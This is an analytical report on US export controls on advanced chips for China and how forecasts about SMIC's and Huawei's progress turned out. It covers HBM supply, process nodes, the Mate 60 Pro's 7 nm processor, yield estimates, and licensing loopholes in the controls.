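# Forecasts of Chinese AI chip progress under export controls, and how they turned out

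## The chips, the controls and how a forecast can be scored

Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and to the machines and software used to make them. It first restricted sales to individual companies: ZTE, a telecoms firm, in April 2018, and Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, in May 2019. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to China as a whole. The Netherlands and Japan, which also have companies that make chipmaking machines, tightened their own rules in 2023. By then the main target was artificial intelligence. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised processors at once, and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these processors.

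Officials, bank analysts, think tanks and chip companies have predicted how far behind the export controls would leave China. By December 2026, many of those predictions can be checked against what happened. Checking them requires some care, because forecasters use "chip" for different objects and "make" for anything from a handful of samples to mass production.

### What goes into an AI accelerator

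An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative. A finished accelerator is a package that holds several pieces of silicon called dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the supply of computing power for AI, describes two main components, the compute die (or logic die), which does the calculation, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the compute die, so that they can hold data close to it and deliver it fast. Both components rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of very short connections.

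A compute die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large compute dies to eight HBM stacks. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, also has two compute dies, each about 665 square millimetres.

A company that wants to build accelerators therefore needs wafers from an advanced factory (the discs of silicon that it cuts into dies), memory stacks, and room on a packaging line that can assemble them. The scarcest of these sets the total:

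$$N = y \times \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{S}{s},\ P\right)$$

Here D is the number of working compute dies and d is the number each package needs. S and s are the same quantities for memory stacks, P is the number of packages the assembly line can handle, and y is the share that survive assembly. A Blackwell GPU needs eight HBM stacks, so eight million stacks can supply at most a million GPUs, even if there are enough dies for three million. In a year when memory is short, even an accurate forecast of wafer output is therefore a poor guide to accelerator output. Epoch AI considers HBM the binding constraint on Huawei in 2026.

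The type of memory in a chip can change, though. Huawei's 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM, with half the bandwidth of the 910C. A forecast of Huawei's output that divided its HBM supply by a fixed number of stacks per chip would have left out the 950PR.

### Nodes, lithography and yield

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry names nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. The number no longer corresponds to the size of any particular feature, so density is more informative. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced contract manufacturer of logic chips, calls its successive processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing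 Company (TSMC) process used for Nvidia's new Rubin GPU fits about 224 million.

Factories print these transistors by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. The shorter wavelength draws finer lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies complete EUV machines, and China has never received one. Gregory Allen's testimony to a Senate committee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), cites a report that SMIC ordered one in April 2018.

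A factory without EUV can still get fine features by multipatterning, which means splitting one layer of the design into two or more coarser patterns and printing them in turn. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of misalignment. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. Denying China EUV machines therefore did not rule out its making 7 nm chips.

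Multipatterning can reduce yield, the share of dies or packages that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI suspects that this is why Huawei shrank its compute dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 is likely to depend much more on SMIC. A company can still make chips when yield is poor, but it gets fewer working chips and each one costs more.

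### The controls from 2019 to 2026

Washington has relied mainly on two legal instruments. One is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may send American goods or technology to without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), on the ground that Huawei had broken sanctions on Iran. The listing left a gap, because chips made abroad often fell outside American jurisdiction, and Huawei was designing its own chips and having TSMC make them.

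The foreign direct product rule addresses that gap by claiming US authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) applied a version to Huawei in May of that year, covering chips Huawei had designed, and in August extended it to any chip made with American technology. According to CSIS, Huawei used loopholes in the earlier rules to stockpile on a huge scale.

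| Date | Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei's Entity List entry | In force |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | In force |
| December 2020 | SMIC's Entity List entry | In force, with wider equipment rules on top |
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | In force, amended several times |
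| October 2023 (effective 17 November) | Lower chip thresholds, more equipment, more countries | In force |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on HBM; wider reach over foreign-made equipment | In force |
| Mid-2025 | Clearance of Nvidia's H20 for China | Nvidia ships no licensed chips of this generation to China |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Rule in force; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
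| 19 November 2026 | Licences for renting out chips abroad to Chinese companies | New; existing providers have until February 2027 |

The listing of SMIC shows how far a control's wording can fall short of its purpose. The Commerce Department said it would normally deny licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Hardly any machine fits that description, because according to CSIS, nearly all the equipment for 10 nm also works for 14 nm, and factories moving between the two sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of it. Exporters pointed this out in their applications, and officials followed the wording and approved them. Between November 2020 and April 2021, SMIC's suppliers received 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion.

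The October 2022 rules dropped the focus on single companies. They covered powerful chips bound for China, the equipment to make such chips, and help from American citizens and companies, according to the background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) followed a year later. The 2022 rule had judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, which a designer could reduce without giving up much computing power. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rule replaced that test with one of performance density and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to hinder resale. The December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and exporters had to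 comply with that control from 31 December.

Since 2025 the United States has both tightened and loosened its policy. In May 2025 the Bureau warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In the same announcement it dropped enforcement of a Biden-era plan to ration AI chips worldwide. That summer it let Nvidia sell China the H20, which is weaker than the company's main products. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the H20 was cleared half a year before the H200. In December President Trump said he would also allow the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent of sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

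The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to a set level of performance. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The Chinese government also had reservations, and steered companies towards domestic processors. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a reason or said whether the halt is permanent.

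Two days later a new restriction took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, above all Malaysia, without importing any. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023, scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the new rule as an addition to existing licence requirements for some 40 countries and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

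### Five things that people forecast

The most familiar forecasts predict how small a process node SMIC can reach, and when. Node names are labels rather than measurements, so two analysts can agree on every physical fact and still score a forecast differently. Epoch AI, for example, calls N+3 a 7 nm process in one passage and a "5–7 nm equivalent" in another. Transistor density is a firmer basis for scoring when someone has taken a chip apart and measured it.

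Forecasters count chips either in devices or in H100-equivalents. The total in H100-equivalents is the sum of each chip's TPP divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia (1.5 million to 5.9 million), but less than 4 percent as many H100-equivalents (880,000 to 23 million).

Domestic HBM means memory stacks from Chinese makers, chiefly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Forecasters express it in stacks, gigabytes or the number of accelerators it could equip. That number depends on which accelerator they assume.

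A forecast can express Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's as a ratio or as a delay in years, and the two measures may support different conclusions. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, but it also expects the performance ratio between the two companies' best chips to rise from 6.75 in 2026 to roughly 17.5 in 2027. It would be fair to say either that Huawei is keeping pace or that it is falling further behind. The ratio also depends on what the forecaster measures. The 6.75 figure is for peak arithmetic on four-bit numbers. On memory bandwidth per dollar, Huawei's 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 if it sells for the $20,000 that Epoch assumes.

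The last quantity is the model lag, the time between a leading American model reaching some level of measured capability and a Chinese model reaching it. The hardware lag, by contrast, compares chips or manufacturing processes. A forecaster who predicts the model lag from the hardware lag is also assuming how much chips matter, and that assumption may be wrong even if the hardware forecast is right.

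### How wording changes the score

The H200 illustrates the difference between chips approved for export to China under the new policy and chips delivered. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes the same records as approved "shipments" of nearly 900,000 chips, which a hurried reader could take for deliveries. In July, after those approvals had been granted, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

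Later figures do not settle how many H200s China obtained. Financial Express relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to late October. At $25,000 a chip, the bottom of Allen's range for leading accelerators, that would pay for about 96,000. Sales in other quarters or through intermediaries may account for the rest, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. A forecast of "half a million H200s for China in 2026" could be scored as right or wrong depending on whether it meant chips sold, shipped or delivered to the mainland.

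Predictions about Huawei have the same problem, because capacity, output and shipments are different quantities. A factory's capacity is what it could process with every machine busy, its output is the working chips it makes, and its shipments are what customers receive. Stockpiling adds to the differences. Huawei stockpiled compute dies and HBM in 2024 and 2025 and packaged many of them later, so its accelerator output in a given year can't be used to infer what Chinese factories made that year. Each 910C also contains two dies, so a forecast of a million dies implies at most 500,000 accelerators, and fewer after packaging failures.

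Whether China can make 7 nm chips also depends on the type of chip and the volume. CSIS notes that SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, but these were for mining cryptocurrency and had a simpler layout than a phone's main processor. The more complex kind reached the public in August 2023, in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. A prediction in October 2022 that China could not make 7 nm chips was therefore already false, but a prediction that it could not make complex ones in volume could still have turned out to be right.

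Scoring a forecast also requires deciding whether chips with foreign parts count. A teardown of the 910C found compute dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei designed and sold the chip, so it belongs in a count of Huawei's output, but it is weak evidence of self-sufficiency. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce just under 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 using all its sources of memory, but could stay around 1 percent through 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

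### Aims, forecasts and conditions

Much of what people later remember as a failed forecast was a policy aim. *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (Export Compliance Daily, 2020) reports that a Commerce official called the SMIC listing a "forward-looking technology redline", an aim that failed when SMIC crossed the line. The official also made a factual claim, that to reach production at 10 nm and below "they certainly would need a U.S. tool". That claim has held up rather well, since CSIS finds it clear that SMIC relied on American technology for the Mate 60's processor. But the official was wrong, or at least too hopeful, about what the government would do with that dependence.

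The October 2022 rules were more ambitious still, since according to CSIS the Biden administration wanted them to push Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14 nm. SMIC advanced instead, though the memory maker YMTC had to abandon a planned product. The CSIS paper also warns against concluding that the controls are useless just because they have not achieved everything they were meant to. Allen later noted that China came to dominate solar cells without any American export controls on the equipment, so the presence or absence of controls cannot by itself explain how fast a Chinese industry advances. Whether a forecast was accurate and whether a policy was worthwhile are separate questions, and only the first can be answered without guessing what would have happened without the policy.

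Other statements are forecasts with a condition attached. The historian Chris Miller said the November 2026 rule on rented chips was "a pretty big shift" if it came with "at least half-hearted enforcement". Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* quotes him and also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies 24 percent of China's AI computing power. If officials do not enforce the rule and Chinese companies go on renting, Miller will not have been wrong. But "half-hearted" has no measure, so people could disagree about whether his condition was met. Epoch AI makes a more precise conditional forecast that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China makes for it, its computing output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Both the condition and the result are given as numbers,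 although the amount smuggled would be hard to verify.

A forecast should be scored only on the specific thing it predicted, for the date it gave and under the condition it assumed. If that condition was not met, the forecast is void and counts for neither side. This applies to any prediction from before December 2025 that assumed the American ban on chips like the H200 would continue. A target counts as a forecast only if someone also said it would be met. Most figures for Huawei's production are outside estimates, so a forecast within the best estimate's margin of error has not failed, even if it misses the central figure.

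### Who makes the forecasts

Officials make forecasts while defending a policy, and their forecasts change when the policy does. In 2020, Commerce officials stressed what SMIC could not do without American tools. In January 2026, Kessler defended looser rules by saying that selling the H200 to China under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That is also a prediction, but it can't be tied to a date.

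Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and high estimates of what Huawei can do help its case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Nvidia is also more involved in making the rules than an ordinary commentator. Khaleej Times reports that, according to a committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter, the Commerce Department showed the company its draft conditions for H200 sales, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position to American agencies. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of what they proposed.

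At an engineering conference in 2026, Huawei set out a roadmap in which the performance of its chips doubles with each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Huawei has reason to be optimistic because it wants to win customers and satisfy the government, but the roadmap includes dates and specifications that outsiders can check. Chinese chip buyers have been more pessimistic. Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025, in a remark quoted by Allen, that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. Tencent would gain from looser controls, so it has a reason to overstate their effect, but admitting that it is short of computing power also reflects badly on the company.

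Banks and research firms write for investors, who care more about revenue and factory utilisation than about who is ahead. Bernstein Research judged in September 2024 that China would probably beat its government's "Made in China 2025" targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen infers from this forecast that progress has depended more on how complex each segment is than on how hard the US government pressed.

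Independent institutes don't sell chips, and they tend to explain how they reach their estimates. Their authors can still hold firm views on policy. Allen, a former Defense Department official, told the Senate that he considers the controls on manufacturing equipment the most important. Their evidence also isn't always independent. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expected shipments. But half of Epoch's total, 750,000 units of the 950PR, is based on a press report of Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

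## Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and the 7 nm chip of 2023

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone whose 7 nm processor came from a SMIC factory in Shanghai. The United States had twice tried to prevent this. The 2020 listing of SMIC was meant to hold the company above 10 nm, and the rules of October 2022 were meant to push Chinese logic chips back to the level before 14 nm. Washington had for years tried to keep China a fixed distance behind the best chips, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch describe this change in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, written about three weeks after the launch.

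### Predictions that Huawei and SMIC would stall

Huawei's best phones ran on Kirin processors, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and TSMC made. American export rules of May 2020 ended that arrangement. That August, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said "this year may be the last generation of Huawei Kirin high-end chips". Fortune (2020) quoted him and added that SMIC was generations behind TSMC and "wouldn't be able to produce the chip designs Huawei creates".

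For three years both statements looked right. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, and early in 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019, according to CSIS. But Yu had said only "may", and Fortune was describing SMIC's factories as they were in 2020, without estimating how long that would last.

Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, made a bolder forecast in the same article. If TSMC could not supply Huawei, he said, "Huawei will lose the 5G market very fast". He meant network equipment, where Huawei led the world. TSMC did stop supplying Huawei, but Huawei kept its place in that market. It had sold off most of its consumer phone business as a new company, Honor, and saved its stockpile of chips for networks and premium phones.

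Gregory Allen made the most detailed forecast about the October 2022 rules in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published that month. He wrote that the US government wanted to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level". He forecast that without spare parts and support staff from American suppliers, the advanced factories at SMIC and the memory maker YMTC "may be forced to slow or halt production". He called the rules "a devastating blow for the makers of advanced chips in China".

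The forecast of a "devastating blow" held for YMTC, at least for a while, but was wrong about SMIC within a year. In February 2023 SMIC said it would expand faster despite weak demand, and in June it was still delivering 14 nm chips to customers. Allen's remark about halting production was not strictly wrong, because it said only that this "may" happen.

Part of the problem was the date from which SMIC's progress was measured. Allen wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nm only in 2022, eight years after Intel. But his later CSIS paper on the Mate 60 says SMIC was processing 3,000 wafers a month at its 14 nm factory in late 2019 and claimed capacity for 15,000 by the end of 2020. Counting from 2019, SMIC was five years behind Intel. A reader who thought SMIC had only just mastered 14 nm would naturally be astonished by a 7 nm phone chip ten months later.

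Allen identified the way around the controls, a "complicated, expensive, and risky" path on which a company would design chips in China with pirated older software and make them there with older manufacturing technology. He noted that Huawei had announced something close to this, but he thought the new rules had closed that path too. He also pointed out that Chinese companies had been buying far more equipment than the market needed, with consequences that were "not yet clear" when he wrote but became clearer when the phone went on sale.

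### The Kirin 9000s

Huawei launched the phone while Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary responsible for the export controls, was visiting China. Chinese state media immediately published editorials declaring that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". Huawei did not explain where the processor came from, so outsiders had to take the phone apart to find out.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that reverse-engineers chips, found that the Kirin 9000s processor had a die of 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5 nm in 2020. Marks on the die indicated that SMIC had made the new chip. To identify the process, analysts measured the spacing of the transistor gates, of the fins that carry current beneath them, and of the wiring in the lowest layers. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than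 those of any 5 nm process TechInsights had seen. The company concluded that SMIC had used N+2, its second 7 nm-class process.

CSIS judges the chip's design at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7 nm era. Huawei had put the 5G modem on the same die as the main processor, three years before Apple expected to do so. But the manufacturing process was old by world standards. Huawei had first launched a 7 nm phone processor in August 2018, weeks after Apple, as Allen recalled in his 2025 testimony. Its 2023 chip was therefore made at a node it had used five years earlier, and one node behind its own 2020 phones. The month after the Mate 60 Pro launched, Apple announced phones with a 3 nm chip.

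The phone's memory chips came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei and would investigate how Huawei got them. Industry officials told CSIS that HiSilicon had most likely used pirated copies of American design software, because Huawei had not claimed to have working 14 nm tools of its own until March 2023.

On the day of the findings, Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, said the result "may likely be even greater restrictions than what exist today". The Commerce Department issued tighter restrictions in October.

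### What outsiders could have known

SMIC's 7 nm process had been publicly known for more than a year. In July 2022 TechInsights reported on a chip it had bought on the open market, a Bitcoin-mining processor from a company called MinerVa. According to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, MinerVa said the chip had been in production since July 2021. The chip measured only 19.3 square millimetres, less than a fifth of the later Kirin. Mining chips are also easier to manufacture because they lack the dense blocks of fast memory that a phone processor needs, so an observer could reasonably have doubted that the process would work for a phone.

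Some people disputed the 7 nm label. A logic chip's density depends on the size of its standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers build circuits. A cell's height is the number of wiring tracks across it multiplied by the spacing between tracks, and its width depends on the spacing between gates. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (September 2022), Scotten Jones, a specialist in manufacturing processes, found that SMIC's wiring and gate spacings were the same as those of TSMC's 10 nm process. But SMIC's cells were 6 tracks high instead of 8.25, which made them 27 percent shorter. Jones estimated the density at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7 nm processes, and accepted SMIC's process as 7 nm class.

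Jones then asked what SMIC could do next without EUV machines. The simplest step was to keep the short cells and tighten the spacings to match TSMC's first 7 nm process, which also didn't use EUV. Jones called the resulting second-generation 7 nm process "a reasonable goal for SMIC for 2023". The Mate 60 Pro went on sale less than twelve months later. His prediction was the most exact of those made before the launch, since it named the company, the type of process and the year. He based it on measurements of SMIC's existing chip, while most other forecasters worked from what the rules forbade.

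Analysts looking at the same mining chip disagreed about how many 7 nm chips SMIC could make. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC to "ramp their 7nm over time to very large volumes", because almost all the equipment for its 14 nm process also worked at 7 nm. Jason Abt of TechInsights thought the difficulty of making 7 nm chips without EUV would matter more, and wrote in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that "we expect that their production capability is very limited". Abt may well have been right about 2022, but SemiAnalysis's argument about equipment was a better guide to the following two years.

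SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, according to CSIS. In March of that year Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called reports of a 7 nm process at SMIC "incorrect" and attributed them to SMIC's favourable comparisons of N+1 with its rivals' 7 nm. TechInsights later put N+1 in the 7 nm group because of its cell height, as Clarke reported in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. Gu was right that N+1 was not quite what others sold as 7 nm, but it would have been wrong to conclude from his correction that SMIC had nothing comparable.

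TechPowerUp's *SMIC 7nm-class N+1 Foundry Node Going Live by Q4-2020* reported SMIC's own target of small-scale N+1 production by the end of 2020, with a 63 percent reduction in the area of logic circuits compared with 14 nm. In December 2020, a resignation letter from Liang Mong-song, SMIC's joint chief executive, reached the press. Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* printed a translation, in which Liang wrote that N+1 was in mass production, that development of 7 nm was complete, and that "risk" production, the trial stage before full production, would begin the following April. He mentioned waiting for EUV machines only for 5 nm and 3 nm.

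Zafar read the letter more pessimistically, arguing that SMIC would be unable to catch up quickly if Liang left and took his engineers with him. Liang stayed, so that forecast was never tested. Outsiders had some reason to discount the letter, since Liang was boasting during a dispute with his board, but its dates fit the mining chip of July 2021 well.

### The words "uniquely required"

SMIC still needed machines, and the "uniquely required" wording of its 2020 listing let it buy them. In the month of the listing, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio told the Commerce Secretary that the restrictions would be "utterly ineffective". Their letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020), cites TSMC's public comments that factories can reuse nearly 95 percent of the tools from older generations.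 They added that SMIC expected no material harm to its short-term operations. They asked the Secretary to set the threshold at 16 nm and replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing".

This was also a forecast, and it was correct. McCaul and Rubio identified a second gap as well, expecting equipment companies to rearrange their supply chains so that goods fell outside American jurisdiction. According to CSIS, American companies were already making much of their equipment in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and because the listing covered only goods of American origin, some of them did not need a licence to sell it to SMIC.

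In February 2022 two other members of Congress, Senators Bill Hagerty and Tom Cotton, took up the complaint and urged the Commerce Department to close what they called a "loophole", as Euronews (2022) reported. In March Rubio and McCaul (2022) repeated their two requests and asked for a presumption of denial on other goods too, including DUV lithography. The October 2022 rules set the line for logic chips at 16 nm, 22 months after Rubio and McCaul first proposed it.

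Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 the Commerce Department typically denied nearly all license applications for SMIC's most advanced facilities. But by then SMIC had been making 14 nm chips for about two years and owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm. According to CSIS, it still lacked practice in running the process reliably, which the department could not withhold by denying licenses.

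### Could SMIC make the chip at scale?

After the launch, the debate shifted from whether SMIC could make such a chip to how many it could make. On 19 September 2023, Raimondo told a House committee that she had been "upset" by the timing of the launch. She said "the only good news, if there is any" was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture 7-nanometer [chips] at scale" (Toh, *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*).

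Taken literally, this statement described what American officials knew three weeks after the launch, and it may have been true. It gave no number or date, but others treated it as a forecast. Schleich and Reinsch of CSIS wrote that it "confirmed these suspicions" about China's limits. They thought that as few as 15 percent of the dies on a wafer might work, that the new phones could be "a small fraction" of Huawei's range, and that SMIC's production would probably be "unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term".

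Allen's paper for the same think tank, published soon afterwards, had quite different figures. His industry sources put SMIC's yield at about 50 percent. They put its capacity for advanced wafers at 35,000 a month, with roughly a third going to 7 nm. He assumed that a wafer holds about 550 of the Kirin dies and costs $10,000, which is comparable to what Apple paid TSMC at 7 nm. A third of 35,000 wafers a month is 140,000 a year, and the rest is arithmetic:

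| Share of dies that work | Working processors per wafer | Processors per year | Wafer cost per working processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Schleich and Reinsch's low case) | 83 | 12 million | $121 |
| 50% (Allen's industry sources) | 275 | 39 million | $36 |
| 76% (TSMC's early 7 nm production, 2017) | 418 | 59 million | $24 |

Whether SMIC could supply a large phone business or only a niche product therefore depends on its yield. Yield matters less to whether the phone could be profitable. Even at 15 percent yield, a processor would cost about $121 if each wafer cost $10,000, and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a research company in Tokyo, estimated in 2022 that Apple was paying $110 for each of its 4 nm chips. SMIC's wafers probably cost more than $10,000 to make, because they need extra passes through the lithography machines. If they cost twice as much, each processor would cost $242 at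 15 percent yield and $73 at 50 percent. The higher figure would be a heavy cost even for an expensive phone, but the lower one would not.

A government willing to pay can also sustain unprofitable chip production. Allen calculated that $4.2 billion a year would buy the entire output of a 7 nm factory producing 35,000 wafers a month. In September 2023, Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing a new $40 billion chip fund.

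Huawei's next flagship phones, the Pura 70 series, came out in April 2024, also with a 7 nm SMIC processor. Market researchers put Huawei's 2024 phone shipments in China at more than 40 million. Some of those were cheaper models with older or foreign chips, so the number with 7 nm processors was smaller. The total is still hard to reconcile with the low case in the table, which would have supplied 12 million phones and left nothing for Huawei's AI accelerators. Either the yield was well above 15 percent or SMIC had added a good deal of capacity, and probably both.

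The claim that the phone was a one-off was therefore disproved within eight months. Schleich and Reinsch's "small fraction" also looks wrong. Their claim about profit remains unresolved because neither company publishes what the chips cost. On the optimistic side, analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers said the company expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC processors, but it probably fell short of that. Raimondo's statement can't be scored without a definition of "at scale", but it was a poor basis for planning for 2024.

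### Backfire, or too little too late?

Critics of the export controls took the phone as proof that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. While Huawei could use TSMC, it sent its best designs there, and SMIC had to develop its advanced processes without its most capable potential customer. Once the United States cut off Huawei's access to TSMC, Huawei had to get SMIC's processes to work. In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei and SMIC at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, together with two makers of chip equipment, AMEC and Naura. Revenue at the ten largest Chinese equipment companies rose 39 percent in the first half of that year, according to figures in CSIS's paper.

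Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying as hard as it could. It had set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an industrial goal in 2015. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* quotes a senior American official as saying that before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven", though the official had a policy to defend. The paper also argues that the American action against ZTE in 2018 had led China's leaders to see chips mainly as a matter of national security. If so, the October 2022 rules may have added little to China's determination because earlier controls had already raised it.

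YMTC's history supports that interpretation. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, the company began replacing its American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on the effort full time. Allen reads this as evidence that fear of future controls was enough to prompt the change. He accepts that the controls increased the desire for Chinese equipment, but denies that this amounts to "accelerated indigenization", which also depends on whether Chinese companies can build what they want.

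The Mate 60 is weak evidence that Chinese equipment makers could replace foreign machines. Experts told CSIS that all Chinese equipment makers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs. SMIC's achievement was learning to get more out of foreign machines. Critics can reasonably argue that the controls sped up SMIC's 7 nm process through Huawei's orders, but the phone doesn't support the same argument about Chinese lithography or inspection machines.

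Members of Congress who wanted stricter controls drew the opposite lesson, that the rules had come late and had gaps. The dates support the first point. Japan's equipment controls took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, after the phone had gone on sale. China's imports of chipmaking equipment for June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5.0 billion in 2023, mostly from those two countries. In October 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023), McCaul and Representative Mike Gallagher accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of a "loophole-riddled licensing policy" and said that it "has been enabling SMIC's rise for more than a decade".

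The evidence on leaks is more mixed. The October 2022 rules barred sales to SMIC's most advanced factories but allowed many sales to its others, provided the exporter did not know of a forbidden use. In a letter to the Commerce Department, McCaul (2024) complained that one of the unrestricted factories was joined to a restricted one by a "wafer bridge", a link for moving wafers between buildings. He called SMIC's progress at 7 nm "a smoking gun" for breaches of export law. But that progress does not prove a breach, because SMIC had legally bought much of what it needed before the rules changed. One of CSIS's sources said illegal diversion of parts and materials was "rampant", while others called the rumours about complete machines "entirely false" and blamed third parties for diverting components.

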